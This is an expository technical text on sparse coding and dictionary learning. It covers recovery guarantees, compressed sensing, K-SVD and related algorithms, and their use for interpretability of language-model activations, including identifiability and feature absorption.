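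Suppose a dictionary for signals of 2,304 samples contains every single-sample spike and every sinusoid in the Fourier matrix. Its coherence is 1/48, and a sharper theorem for pairs of bases like this guarantees uniqueness for codes with fewer than 48 atoms. This limit is exact in the worst case, because a train of 48 evenly spaced spikes is also a sum of 48 sinusoids. But such a coincidence requires a very regular arrangement of atoms. In simulations cited by Bruckstein and colleagues, L1 minimisation typically recovered random codes in these dictionaries when the number of atoms used was up to about a quarter of the number of samples, or 576 here.

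For Gaussian dictionaries, mathematicians have located the boundary between typical success and typical failure. When m is much larger than d, L1 minimisation nearly always succeeds if k is below

d / (2 ln(m/d))

and nearly always fails above it. With d = 2,304 and m = 16,384 the formula gives about 590 active atoms. That is somewhat too high, since m is only seven times d, but even a few hundred is far beyond the 4 that coherence guarantees for the same random dictionary.

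### Compressed sensing

These results became famous through compressed sensing, in which an engineer chooses the dictionary. Suppose we want to measure a list α of m numbers and know that only k of them are nonzero, but not which ones. Measuring each number separately takes m measurements. Compressed sensing instead takes d random weighted sums of the list, x = Dα, and then computes α by L1 minimisation. Emmanuel Candès, Justin Romberg and Terence Tao announced their first results in 2004, and their work and Donoho's appeared in 2006. Both showed that d can be far smaller than m. With Gaussian weights, the required d is of order k log(m/k).

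One use is faster magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). A scanner records the Fourier coefficients of an image a few at a time, so recording fewer of them shortens the scan. The image usually isn't sparse pixel by pixel, but as *Image Reconstruction Using Analysis Model Prior* explains, such signals have sparse codes in some other fixed dictionary, such as one made of wavelets. The computer looks for a sparse wavelet code that agrees with the recorded coefficients.

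Much of the theory rests on the restricted isometry property, which Candès and Tao introduced. A dictionary has this property of order s, with constant δ, if

(1 − δ)‖α‖² ≤ ‖Dα‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖α‖²

for every code α with at most s nonzero coefficients. In other words, D nearly preserves the lengths of sparse codes. The useful order is 2k, because the difference between two k-sparse codes has up to 2k nonzero coefficients. If δ is below 1 at that order, two different k-sparse codes can't produce the same point. If it is below about 0.41, L1 minimisation recovers every k-sparse code exactly, and with noisy data its error stays in proportion to the noise.

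The logarithm comes from counting the possible supports. For any one set of 2k atoms, the probability that a random D distorts lengths too much falls exponentially as d grows. The number of such sets grows roughly like (m/k) to the power 2k. Once d exceeds a constant times k log(m/k), the probability for each set is so small that D is unlikely to distort lengths too much on any of them.

Because the property concerns groups of 2k atoms, it can give useful guarantees where coherence, which depends only on pairs, gives almost none. But there is no known efficient way to check the property for a given large dictionary, so the guarantees mostly apply to random matrices.

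### Linear encoding and linear reading

L1 minimisation and matching pursuit are nonlinear, because the code they return for a sum of two points need not be the sum of the two codes. A linear probe reads a coefficient much more simply, by taking the inner product of x with a fixed vector. But linear probes cannot always read the coefficients back, even when the data are a linear combination of atoms. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) therefore distinguish linear representation, which means that the data are a linear combination of atoms, from linear accessibility, which means that linear probes can read the coefficients.

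In the three-atom dictionary, matching pursuit recovers every one-atom code exactly, but no linear probe for d₃ can be accurate on all three atoms. A perfect probe would return 1 on d₃ and 0 on d₁ and d₂. But d₃ = 0.6 d₁ + 0.8 d₂, so the probe's reading on d₃ must equal 0.6 times its reading on d₁ plus 0.8 times its reading on d₂. If every reading is within e of its target, the reading on d₃ is at least 1 − e and at most 1.4e, so e is at least 1/2.4, or about 0.42.

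Garg and colleagues asked how many dimensions it takes for linear probes to read every coefficient to within a fixed error ε, for all k-sparse codes with coefficients between −1 and 1. To get an upper bound on this number, they used the atoms as probes. Each other active atom then changes a reading by at most μ, so the total error stays within ε if μ is at most ε/k. Random atoms achieve this when d is of order k² log m.

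The lower limit is harder to prove, because probes can point in different directions from the atoms. The matrix of every probe's reading on every atom must be close to the identity, yet its rank is at most d. A matrix of low rank can't be close enough to the identity, so any sufficiently large group of atoms contains a pair in which one atom noticeably changes the reading of the other's probe. A theorem about graphs then shows that at least 2k other atoms noticeably change the reading of some probe. At least k of them change it in the same direction, so a code that activates those k gives an error above ε.

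Barin-Pacela and colleagues evaluate these formulas for a million possible atoms with 100 active at once. The table sets the unknown constants to one and adds the corresponding figure for the upper limit.

| Method of reading | Scaling formula | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear | k ln(m/k) | 920 |
| Linear, necessary | k² ln(m/k) / ln k | 20,000 |
| Linear, sufficient | k² ln m | 138,000 |

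A model with 4,096 dimensions would have enough for nonlinear recovery but too few for linear recovery. These estimates are only orders of magnitude, because the constants matter. For L1 minimisation on a random dictionary, the boundary formula above gives about 1,300 dimensions instead of 920.

Adding a bias and a ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, doesn't remove the k² requirement, because they never reverse the order of two readings. If a probe's reading is sometimes higher when its atom is absent than when it is present, no threshold can separate the two cases.

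Like the coherence bound, the k² requirement covers every possible code, including the most harmful combinations. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, fixed the support first and then drew the dictionary at random. Without noise, every reading is then within ε of the truth, except with probability p, if

d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/p).

This grows with k instead of k². Ivanitskiy and colleagues found a similar gap for codes made of zeros and ones, which they read with one linear step, a bias and a ReLU. With suitable dictionaries, this method works for up to about d/log m active atoms chosen at random, but only for about √d in the worst case.

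Linear reading still needs many dimensions despite the better scaling. For a million atoms with 100 active, an error of at most 0.5 and a 1 percent chance of failure, Vompa's formula requires about 15,300 dimensions, more than ten times what L1 minimisation needs in the typical case.

### Dictionaries in neural networks

Klindt and colleagues apply this theory to a neural network by assuming that its activations are a linear function of sparse underlying variables. Even if that is right, the atoms are determined by training rather than drawn at random, and related concepts may get similar directions. Vompa cites "Christmas" and "December" as features that can share a direction because they often occur together. The overlap then helps a probe on familiar text, but it could cause errors on text about Christmas in July.

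High coherence doesn't prove that recovery will fail. It may come from a single pair of similar atoms among thousands, which is why Valentin and colleagues call it a "blunt instrument." They suggest the restricted isometry property as a more nuanced measure, but leave studying it on transformer activations to future work. Garg and colleagues show that linear probes can read atoms accurately even when the atoms all point in nearly the same direction. A probe for "cat" only has to be nearly perpendicular to the other atoms, such as the one for "happy", and doesn't have to point in the same direction as the "cat" atom.

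The theorem for orthogonal matching pursuit also requires the residual, the part of an activation that the atoms miss, to be less than half the size of the smallest coefficient. Some dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet left 35 percent of the variance unexplained, in which case the residual is typically about 0.6 times as long as the activation measured from its mean. With hundreds of active atoms, the smallest coefficient is likely to be much smaller than that, so the theorem is unlikely to apply.

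The main limitation of these guarantees is that they all assume the dictionary is known, and nobody knows a network's true dictionary. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested how much this matters on artificial data whose atoms they knew. With the true dictionary, FISTA almost perfectly recovered combinations of atoms that were absent from the training data, at every size they tried. It did not do so with a dictionary learned by a sparse autoencoder, because many of the learned atoms pointed in substantially wrong directions.

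## Learning the dictionary: K-SVD and its relatives

### Alternating between codes and atoms

When the dictionary is unknown, we have to learn both the atoms and the codes, and each depends on the other. Most algorithms start with a rough guess at the dictionary and alternate between two steps. The first holds the dictionary fixed and finds a sparse code for every data point. The second holds the codes fixed, or only their supports, and changes the atoms to reduce the reconstruction error. This is called alternating minimisation, and the two loops of Olshausen and Field's algorithm are an early example.

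Let X be the matrix whose columns are the n data points, and Γ the matrix whose columns are their codes. The usual goal is to minimise

‖X − DΓ‖²,

the sum of all squared errors, with at most k nonzero entries in each column of Γ and atoms of length one. If an L1 penalty replaces the limit k, each of the two steps on its own has no suboptimal local minima. The combined problem does have them, so the algorithm can stop at a dictionary that neither step can improve, even though a better one exists.

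The clustering algorithm k-means is a special case of dictionary learning in which each point uses one atom, the coefficient is fixed at one and the atoms can have any length. Finding the code means finding the nearest atom to each point, and the best new position for an atom is the mean of the points that use it. The algorithm can stop at a dictionary that is not the best one. Suppose the points are (0, 0), (0, 1), (3, 0) and (3, 1), and the two atoms start at (1.5, 0) and (1.5, 1). The two lower points are nearest to the first atom and the two upper points are nearest to the second. Both atoms are already at the mean of their points, so the algorithm stops with a squared error of 9. With atoms at (0, 0.5) and (3, 0.5), the error would be 1.

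### The method of optimal directions

When the codes are fixed, finding the best atoms is an ordinary least-squares problem, and one formula solves it for all of them at once:

D = XΓᵀ(ΓΓᵀ)⁻¹.

Kjersti Engan and colleagues built the method of optimal directions on this formula in 1999. The method alternates between applying the formula and running matching pursuit or a similar search, and it rescales the atoms to length one. In *K-SVD*, Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006) point out that Olshausen and Field's rule moves toward the same solution in small steps. If the codes stayed fixed, enough of those steps would reach it.

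In a small example, the atoms are d₁ = (1, 0, 0) and d₂ = (0, 0, 1), the data points are (2, 1, 0), (1, 2, 3) and (0, 0, 4), and k = 2. Matching pursuit gives the codes (2, 0), (1, 3) and (0, 4). Both atoms are zero in the second coordinate, so the total squared error is 1² + 2² = 5. The formula changes the atoms to (1, 0.71, 0) and (0, 0.16, 1), which reduces the error to 1.24.

The formula requires inverting a matrix with one row and one column per atom, which Aharon and colleagues considered nearly impractical for very large dictionaries. It also leaves the coefficients at the values chosen for the old atoms. In the example, the first atom moves far, but its coefficients are still 2 and 1.

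### K-SVD, one atom at a time

K-SVD updates each atom together with its coefficients:

1. Find a code with at most k atoms for every data point, using any method for sparse inference.
2. Choose an atom dⱼ and gather the points whose codes use it.
3. Subtract from each of these points the contributions of all the other atoms in its code. Put the results side by side as the columns of a matrix E.
4. Find the unit vector u and the list of coefficients c that minimise ‖E − ucᵀ‖². Replace dⱼ with u, and its old coefficients with c.
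5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every other atom, always using the latest atoms and coefficients. Then return to step 1.

In step 4, every column of ucᵀ is a multiple of u, so ucᵀ has rank one. The singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard factorisation, gives the best rank-one fit. K-SVD is named after k-means because it computes K singular value decompositions where k-means computes K means.

In the example, the first two points use d₁. The first point uses no other atom, so its column in E is (2, 1, 0). Subtracting 3d₂ from the second point leaves (1, 2, 0). The best single direction lies midway between these two columns, at u = (0.71, 0.71, 0), with a coefficient of 2.12 for each point. Multiplying u by this coefficient gives (1.5, 1.5, 0), which leaves a squared error of 0.5 per point.

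K-SVD then updates d₂, which the second and third points use. With the new d₁ and without d₂, their residuals are (−0.5, 0.5, 3) and (0, 0, 4). The best fit tilts d₂ only slightly, to (−0.06, 0.06, 1.00).

| Stage | Total squared error |
|---|---|
| Original atoms | 5.00 |
| Method of optimal directions, one update | 1.24 |
| K-SVD, after updating d₁ | 1.00 |
| K-SVD, after updating d₁ and d₂ | 0.82 |

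K-SVD does better here because the coefficients change along with the atoms.

The restriction in step 2 keeps the codes sparse, because a rank-one fit to all the data would usually give the atom a nonzero coefficient on every point. But the restriction also prevents steps 2 to 4 from adding an atom to a code, so the algorithm has to return to step 1 to find better supports.

If k is one, there are no other atoms to subtract, so E contains the data points themselves. If we also fix every coefficient at one and let u have any length, the best u is the mean of those points, which is the k-means update.

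Updating an atom can't increase the error, but a greedy search in step 1 can, because it doesn't always find the best code. Aharon and colleagues suggest keeping a point's old support whenever the new one fits worse, which guarantees that the error never rises. They never needed to do this in their experiments.

### Tests on known atoms and on faces

To test whether K-SVD recovers the atoms that generated the data, Aharon and colleagues drew a random dictionary of 50 atoms in 20 dimensions. They made 1,500 data points from it, each a random combination of three atoms, and added either no noise or one of three levels of noise. K-SVD started from a dictionary of data points and ran for up to 80 iterations, using orthogonal matching pursuit to find codes of three atoms. An original atom counted as recovered if its absolute inner product with some learned atom was above 0.99, which means an angle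 of less than about 8 degrees.

In 50 trials at each noise level, K-SVD recovered more atoms than either the method of optimal directions or a third algorithm based on a prior over dictionaries. The third algorithm came closer to K-SVD when it had more iterations and a dictionary of only 30 atoms, so slow convergence explained part of the gap. The test also favoured sparse coding in general, since the data followed the model exactly apart from the noise and the algorithm was given the true k.

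For images, they trained a dictionary of 441 atoms on 11,000 patches of 8 × 8 pixels from photographs of faces, with up to ten atoms per patch. They compared it with two standard dictionaries of the same size, one made of Haar wavelets, which have sharp steps, and the other of cosines. They tested all three on a photograph of a face left out of the training set, divided into 594 blocks.

In one experiment, they deleted between 20 and 90 percent of the pixels in each block. They computed a sparse code from only the remaining pixels, then multiplied it by the full atoms, which also have values at the missing positions. The learned dictionary filled in the missing pixels more accurately than the other two.

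They also used the dictionaries to compress the image. Below 1.5 bits per pixel, the learned dictionary improved the signal-to-noise ratio by up to 1 to 2 decibels, equivalent to a mean squared error 21 to 37 percent lower at the same file size. The gain is useful, but the learned dictionary was trained on faces and tested on one face, while the other dictionaries were not designed for faces.

### Online dictionary learning

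K-SVD and the method of optimal directions find codes for the whole training set before each round of updates. With millions of points, one round can take a long time. In *Online Learning for Matrix Factorization and Sparse Coding*, Mairal, Bach and colleagues (2009) instead updated the dictionary after every small batch of data.

Their algorithm draws a point x, finds its lasso code α with the current dictionary, and adds the result to two running totals:

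A ← A + ααᵀ and B ← B + xαᵀ.

The matrix A records how strongly each pair of atoms has been active together, and B adds up the data points in proportion to each atom's coefficients. The algorithm then goes through the atoms in turn. With aⱼ and bⱼ as the jth columns of A and B, it computes

u = dⱼ + (bⱼ − Daⱼ)/Aⱼⱼ

and sets dⱼ to u, shortened to length one if it is longer than that. After n points, A equals ΓΓᵀ and B equals XΓᵀ. If the atoms could have any length, repeating these updates would therefore lead to BA⁻¹, the formula of the method of optimal directions. The online algorithm gets there without inverting a matrix or storing any past data.

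The old codes in A and B came from earlier, worse dictionaries, and the algorithm doesn't recompute them. Mairal and colleagues gave recent codes more weight, which helped on large datasets. They also proved that under reasonable assumptions the dictionary approaches the set of stationary points, though not necessarily the best dictionary. At a stationary point, no small change lowers the expected loss to first order.

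In tests on a million image patches, with dictionaries of 256 to 1,024 atoms, the online version beat a batch version of the same program at every training-set size and every level of precision. Plain stochastic gradient descent, which moves the atoms a small step after each batch, did about as well once Mairal and colleagues had carefully tuned its step size. The online algorithm's main advantage over gradient descent is therefore that it has no step size to choose.

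To show that the method scales, they learned 256 atoms from roughly seven million undamaged patches of a 12-megapixel photograph with text printed over it. This took about eight minutes on an eight-core machine. They then used the dictionary to fill in the pixels under the text. Earlier work on the same task had learned its dictionaries from 200,000 patches.

### Non-negative sparse coding

In the methods described so far, atoms can cancel one another because both their entries and their coefficients can be negative. This is awkward when the data are quantities such as brightness and we want the atoms to be parts that add up to a whole. Daniel Lee and Sebastian Seung popularised non-negative matrix factorisation, which forbids negative numbers in both D and Γ. It found parts such as noses and lips in photographs of faces.

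Hoyer (2002), in *Non-negative sparse coding*, added a sparsity penalty to this method. For non-negative data, the cost is

½‖X − DΓ‖² + λ × (the sum of all entries of Γ),

with no negative entries in D or Γ and atoms of length one. Since the coefficients can't be negative, their sum is the L1 norm. Hoyer starts with positive coefficients and repeatedly multiplies each one by a ratio:

αᵢ ← αᵢ (Dᵀx)ᵢ / ((DᵀDα)ᵢ + λ).

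The ratio is never negative, so the coefficients can't become negative. A coefficient stops changing when the inner product of its atom with the residual equals λ, which is the lasso's condition for an active atom. To update the dictionary, Hoyer takes a gradient step, sets any negative entries to zero and rescales the atoms.

Hoyer tested the method on artificial images of 3 × 3 pixels. Each was a sparse combination of ten patterns: six single bars, each a row or column, and four double bars, each made of two neighbouring rows or columns. With ten atoms, non-negative sparse coding found all ten patterns. Non-negative matrix factorisation found the six single bars when it had six atoms, but missed some of them when it had ten.

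The reason is that two single bars make a double bar, so the six single-bar atoms already reproduce every image exactly. Learning the four double-bar atoms therefore can't reduce the error, but it does reduce the penalty. If the pixels in a double bar have brightness 1, the double-bar atom needs a coefficient of √6, or 2.45, while two single-bar atoms need √3 each, a total of 3.46.

Other dictionary learning algorithms can adopt the same constraints. Aharon and colleagues adapted K-SVD in *K-SVD and its Non-Negative Variant for Dictionary Design*. Mairal and colleagues adapted the online algorithm, and their version ran faster than Hoyer's algorithm on faces and natural images.

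### Unused atoms, near-duplicates and bad starts

An atom that no code uses can't improve. K-SVD has no data points to fit it to, the matrix ΓΓᵀ has no inverse, and the online update would divide by zero. Aharon and colleagues replace a rarely used atom with the data point that the dictionary represents worst, scaled to length one. Mairal and colleagues use a random training point instead, which they say solves the problem in most cases.

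Sparse autoencoders have the same problem on a larger scale. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that up to 90 percent of the atoms in a large autoencoder go unused without countermeasures. One method kept the unused share to 7 percent in a dictionary of 16 million atoms for GPT-4. It initializes the encoder as the transpose of the dictionary and trains unused atoms to reproduce what the other atoms leave out.

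Two atoms can also converge on nearly the same direction. This wastes one atom, and because the choice between the two is nearly arbitrary, points with the same content can get different codes. Aharon and colleagues remove one of the two atoms when their absolute inner product exceeds a threshold, and replace it with the data point the dictionary represents worst.

These replacements also help K-SVD escape some local minima, but the result can still depend on the starting dictionary. Data points are a common choice for the initial atoms because the atoms then start in regions that contain data. For difficult problems, Mairal and colleagues suggest starting with a small λ and raising it gradually, though they didn't need to do this themselves. Their three random starts on image patches reached almost the same objective value, but this doesn't show that the atoms were the same.

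### K-SVD on language models

When interpretability researchers at Anthropic took up dictionary learning in 2023, they chose sparse autoencoders over the older algorithms for two reasons, which the Stanford AI Lab quotes in its account of later work. They said that autoencoders scale easily to very large datasets, and they worried that iterative methods might be "too strong" and find features that the model itself can't access. The amount of computation the older algorithms need is still a common objection. *LLM Inference in a Flash!* (2026), which uses dictionaries to compress data that a language model stores while running, describes K-SVD and the method of optimal directions as often too computationally demanding at this scale. Its own method finds codes with a separate search but learns the atoms by gradient descent.

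Valentin and colleagues addressed K-SVD's computational demands with a version called DB-KSVD, for "double-batch". The first kind of batch is a group of atoms. Ordinary K-SVD updates atoms one after another, because each update uses the results of the last. Aharon and colleagues had tried updating them all at once from the same old codes, but this gave worse dictionaries and typically took more than four times as many iterations. DB-KSVD updates 128 atoms at a time on separate processor threads and shares the results before starting on the next 128.

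The second kind of batch is a fresh set of 65,536 activations for each iteration, or 2.6 million over 40 iterations. DB-KSVD also saves time on the rank-one fit by computing only the leading direction instead of the full decomposition. It gets this direction from the d × d matrix EEᵀ, whose size doesn't depend on how many points use the atom.

With activations from Gemma-2-2B, 4,096 atoms and k = 20, a full run took about 8 minutes. Valentin and colleagues estimated from timings on a smaller problem that ordinary K-SVD would take more than 30 days. But at k = 80, a single batch took 338 seconds instead of 5.5, so 40 batches would take almost four hours.

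They compared the dictionaries with sparse autoencoders on six measures from SAEBench:

- **Loss recovered:** how well the language model still predicts text when the reconstructed activations replace the originals.
- **Sparse probing:** how well a few atoms identify a given concept.
- **Absorption:** whether the dictionary keeps distinct concepts apart when they often occur together.
- **Spurious correlation removal:** whether removing a few atoms stops a classifier from relying on an irrelevant cue.
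- **Attribute-value entanglement:** whether one attribute of a thing can change without altering its other attributes.
- **Automated interpretability:** whether a short description written by a language model captures what activates an atom.

With 4,096 atoms, DB-KSVD beat the standard sparse autoencoder, which uses a ReLU and an L1 penalty, on every measure except automated interpretability and one of the sparse probing tests. It was also generally competitive with newer autoencoders, except on automated interpretability. Results were similar with 16,384 atoms and on a second language model, Pythia-160M.

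The weak interpretability scores may be related to coherence. Many of the 4,096 atoms had a close neighbour, especially when k was small, and some pairs had an inner product of almost 1. The threshold rule of Aharon and colleagues would replace one atom in each of those pairs.

Valentin and colleagues tried a different remedy, an ordering borrowed from "Matryoshka" sparse autoencoders. They divided the atoms into groups of 256, 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048, and gave each group an equal share of the k active atoms. The first group learns from the data, and each later group learns from what the earlier groups leave over. This lowered the coherence and improved results on automated interpretability and absorption, but slightly worsened those on loss recovered and spurious correlation removal.

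With 16,384 atoms, the coherence was fairly low even without the ordering, and adding the ordering didn't significantly improve automated interpretability. Both results are consistent with coherence being the cause, but they don't prove it, because the ordering also changes other things.

Valentin and colleagues compared the dictionaries more directly in a test on the image model DINOv2. They used matching pursuit to find the codes for both methods, which removes the autoencoder's encoder from the comparison. They learned 4,096 atoms from about 1.3 million images. The table gives their results for k = 32, with sparse probing limited to one atom per concept.

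| Model | Measure | Sparse autoencoder | DB-KSVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-S (d = 384) | Variance explained | 0.812 | 0.875 |
| | Sparse probing | 0.915 | 0.851 |
| | Automated interpretability | 0.723 | 0.817 |
| DINOv2-B (d = 768) | Variance explained | 0.794 | 0.817 |
| | Sparse probing | 0.932 | 0.893 |
| | Automated interpretability | 0.797 | 0.802 |

DB-KSVD fits the data better than the autoencoder, as one would expect from an algorithm that learned its atoms with matching pursuit, but the autoencoder's atoms are better at isolating a single concept. One possible reason is that about half of the DB-KSVD coefficients were negative, compared with 5 percent for the autoencoder, and an atom whose coefficients can be positive or negative may represent two different concepts.

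Valentin and colleagues suggest that two such different algorithms may perform alike because both are close to the theoretical limit. That is possible, but both also model activations as a sum of a few fixed atoms, and they would be limited in the same way if that model is wrong in some respect.

### Atoms taken straight from the data

K-SVD uses stored data points as its starting dictionary, and *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed, 2025) also uses them as the final one. ITDA starts with a few common activations from a language model, then goes through new ones in order and finds a code for each by matching pursuit. If the squared error exceeds a chosen threshold, it scales the activation to length one and adds it to the dictionary. A lower threshold gives a larger dictionary, and atoms do not change once added.

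As a result, training takes very little data and compute. The dictionaries reached their best performance after 1.2 million tokens, whereas the sparse autoencoders used for comparison had trained on hundreds of millions. On GPT-2 Small, training took about 8 minutes, compared with two to eight hours for an autoencoder. Leask and colleagues could therefore build dictionaries for the 70-billion- and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 on a consumer graphics card, after collecting a million activations. At the time, public sparse autoencoders were available for models with up to 27 billion parameters.

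The saving comes with lower accuracy. When the reconstructions replaced the original activations, ITDA generally did better than standard sparse autoencoders on two Pythia models, but worse than newer ones that fix the number of active atoms. On Gemma 2 2B it did much worse than the available autoencoders. The lower accuracy is unsurprising if activations are sums of many atoms, because a stored activation is then a mixture rather than a single atom.

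Each atom is labeled with the text and token that produced it. In the 70-billion-parameter model, an atom taken from the token "surprising" responded to expressions of surprise. Labels can also mislead, as with an atom that came from the token "a" but responded to offers of help with homework. Leask and colleagues picked these examples by hand, so the examples don't show how often a label is right.

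Labels also let researchers compare models whose activations have nothing in common numerically, by counting the text-and-token pairs their dictionaries share. Leask and colleagues tried to match each layer in one copy of GPT-2 Small to the same layer in another, using five copies trained from different random starts. Using dictionary overlap, they found the right layer 88 percent of the time. On GPT-2 Medium they found it 89 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for the best earlier method they tested.

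## When the learned dictionary is the true one

When Aharon and colleagues tested K-SVD on artificial data, they could compare the learned atoms with the true ones. With real data they would have had only the fit, and for any invertible matrix M with one row and column per atom,

DΓ = (DM)(M⁻¹Γ).

For any invertible matrix M, the dictionary DM can fit the data exactly as well as D. If we know D, we only have to find the codes. Otherwise, sparsity has to rule out every M except those that reorder, flip or rescale the atoms, and whether it can do so depends on the data.

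Suppose a dictionary has three perpendicular atoms, d₁, d₂ and d₃, in three dimensions, and each data point combines two of them. If every point uses d₁ and d₂, the points fill a plane, and any two non-parallel atoms in that plane can reproduce them all. If other points use d₁ and d₃, they fill a second plane, which meets the first along d₁ and so fixes its direction. The other two atoms can still point in any other direction within their planes, until some points use d₂ and d₃ together and fix them as well.

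### Uniqueness from varied data

Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, turned this idea into a theorem. They assume that the data has no noise, each point uses at most k atoms, the spark of the dictionary is greater than 2k, and every possible support occurs often enough with varied coefficients. Under these assumptions, any dictionary of the same size that reproduces the points with at most k atoms each is the true one, apart from the order, sign and scale of its atoms.

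For k = 1, one point per atom is enough. Each point must be a multiple of some atom in the rival dictionary. No two points can be multiples of the same rival atom, because their true atoms would then be parallel. So the rival dictionary has exactly one atom for each true atom.

For larger k, a rival dictionary could use different supports for points that share a support in the true dictionary. But the number of possible supports is finite, so if enough points share a true support, at least k of them must also share a rival support. Those k points span the same subspace as the true atoms in their support, and intersecting such subspaces isolates single atoms, as it did with the planes above.

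Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, allowed noise and needed far fewer supports. Their main requirement is that the supports containing any given atom have only that atom in common. If we arrange nine atoms in a 3 × 3 grid, for example, the three rows and three columns are enough, because each row meets each column in a single atom. These are 6 of the 84 possible three-atom supports. When the noise is small enough, the error in the atoms is at most proportional to it. The theorem also applies when the learned dictionary is too large. If we learn ten atoms in the grid example, we are still guaranteed to recover eight of the true nine.

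These theorems require a great deal of data. The table uses the size of the K-SVD test, m = 50 atoms and k = 3, which gives C = 19,600 possible supports.

| Guarantee | Formula | Sufficient number of points |
|---|---|---|
| Hillar and Sommer, one set of codes for all dictionaries with spark above 2k | kC² | 1.15 billion |
| Garfinkle and Hillar, with noise | m(k − 1)C + m | 1.96 million |
| Hillar and Sommer, random coefficients, one given dictionary | (k + 1)C | 78,400 |

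Aharon and colleagues used only 1,500 points. The numbers in the table are sufficient but probably much larger than necessary. In simulations with a few small sets of supports, Garfinkle and Hillar found that a small fraction of their own number was nearly always enough. But for 16,384 atoms and k = 20, C exceeds 10⁶⁵, so no dataset could meet these conditions.

### Algorithms with guarantees

A uniqueness theorem doesn't provide a way to find the dictionary. *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* (Spielman, Wang and Wright, 2012) gave an efficient algorithm for finding it when the dictionary is square, the data are noiseless, and each coefficient is nonzero at random, independently of the others.

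Each row of Γ lists one atom's coefficients across all the points. Because D is invertible, the rows of X = DΓ span the same space as the rows of Γ. A combination of two rows of Γ is nonzero in nearly twice as many places as either row alone, so the sparsest vectors in that space are the rows of Γ. With high probability, this holds once there are about d log d points. When each point contains only about one atom, fewer points are not enough, because some atoms would probably never appear.

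To find the rows, the algorithm solves a series of linear programs,

minimise ‖wᵀX‖₁ subject to rᵀw = 1,

where r is a data point or the sum of two. The constraint stops w from shrinking to zero. Spielman and colleagues proved that this recovers everything, with high probability, from about d² log² d points if each has at most about √d active atoms. Slightly above that limit, algorithms of this type fail. For Gemma-2-2B, √d is 48, but a square dictionary would have only 2,304 atoms.

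For overcomplete dictionaries, Arora, Ge, Ma and Moitra in 2015 and Agarwal and colleagues in 2016 proved that some alternating algorithms converge to the true atoms. Their proofs assume low coherence, few active atoms, random coefficients and a starting dictionary close to the true one. With such a start, the coding step identifies the active atoms correctly often enough for the next update to bring the dictionary closer to the true one. Other methods can find a suitable starting dictionary by grouping data points that share an atom. Jung, Eldar and Görtz (2015), in *On the Minimax Risk of Dictionary Learning*, cite a proof that one such method needs on the order of m² log m points if the atoms are incoherent enough and only a vanishing fraction is active at once. Low coherence and random coefficients are not guaranteed in trained networks.

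### The least data any method needs

Jung and colleagues also proved a limit in the other direction. For a sufficiently incoherent dictionary, every method has a worst-case expected error of at least

c m² / (SNR × n),

where n is the number of data points, SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio and c is a constant. The error is the sum of squared differences between the true and learned dictionaries. The limit holds however much computation the method uses, and even if we know in advance that the true dictionary lies close to a given one. *Performance Limits of Dictionary Learning for Sparse Coding* (2014) contains an earlier bound that doesn't require incoherence and also suggests about m² points when k is fixed.

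Each atom is active in only a fraction k/m of the points, so for fixed k the error in one atom is proportional to m/n. Summing over the m atoms gives a total error proportional to m²/n, which explains the square in the bound. The bound is less demanding than it looks, because doubling the number of atoms quadruples the data needed for the same total error but only doubles the data needed for the same average error per atom.

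### Atoms that occur together

More data doesn't help if some combinations never occur. Suppose d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0, 1) always appear together, with coefficients in the ratio 3 to 4. Their joint contribution is always a multiple of (0.6, 0.8). A single merged atom in that direction fits the data just as well and needs one coefficient instead of two. The L1 norm of the coefficients also falls, from 1.4 to 1 for a contribution of length one, so optimizing for sparsity favors the wrong dictionary.

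Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, compare this to a person who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk and invents the word "sidewalktree". A tree on its own is then awkward to describe, because it takes a second word to say that the sidewalk is missing. Suppose a dictionary of two atoms contains d₁ and the merged atom. A point with both true atoms needs one coefficient instead of two, but a point with d₂ alone needs two instead of one. On average, the merged dictionary is sparser whenever the pair occurs more often than d₂ does alone.

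If the ratio varies, one merged atom no longer fits the data, but any two different directions in the plane of d₁ and d₂ do. The data then determine the plane but not the atoms, unless we assume something more about the coefficients, such as the independence that ICA relies on.

A related failure needs only one of the atoms to depend on the other. Let d₁ stand for "animal" and d₂ for "dog", so that d₂ never appears without d₁. Points with d₁ alone determine its direction. But for every number λ,

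α₁d₁ + α₂d₂ = (α₁ − λα₂)d₁ + α₂(d₂ + λd₁),

so we can tilt the "dog" atom toward or away from "animal" without using more atoms. If the ratio of the coefficients is nearly constant, some λ makes the coefficient of d₁ almost vanish. The code then gets sparser by dropping "animal" from every text about dogs. This is the absorption that SAEBench measures.

Peng and colleagues found an example in sparse autoencoders trained on text embeddings from a Google model. The table shows how often the atom for text beginning with "a" was active on text beginning with "ab".

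| Atoms in dictionary | k | Active on "ab" text |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 96% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 24% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 95% |

In the middle dictionary, another atom had taken over most of the "ab" text. Its direction was roughly 0.85 times the "ab" atom of the largest dictionary plus 0.36 times the "a" atom. Giving the smaller dictionaries the same k as the largest removed the dip, which suggests that a tight limit on k had contributed to the merger.

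They also point out that some of the freedom in λ is harmless. If coefficients can't be negative, tilting "dog" away from "animal" leaves both atoms active on the same inputs. So we may be able to determine when an atom is active even if we can't determine its direction.

### Agreement between training runs

Researchers often train the same model several times from different random starts and compare the results with each other instead of with the true atoms. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, by Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, defines identifiability this way. An autoencoder is nearly identifiable if two runs on unlimited data give nearly the same atoms and codes, up to order and sign.

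If runs from different random starts return different dictionaries, at most one of them is the true one. Agreement between runs shows that the result doesn't depend on the random start, but it is weaker evidence than a proof of recovery, because the runs all use the same data and objective and can all be wrong in the same way. For example, every run on the data with the 3-to-4 ratio would return the merged atom. PCA also gives the same directions every time, whether or not they match the atoms.

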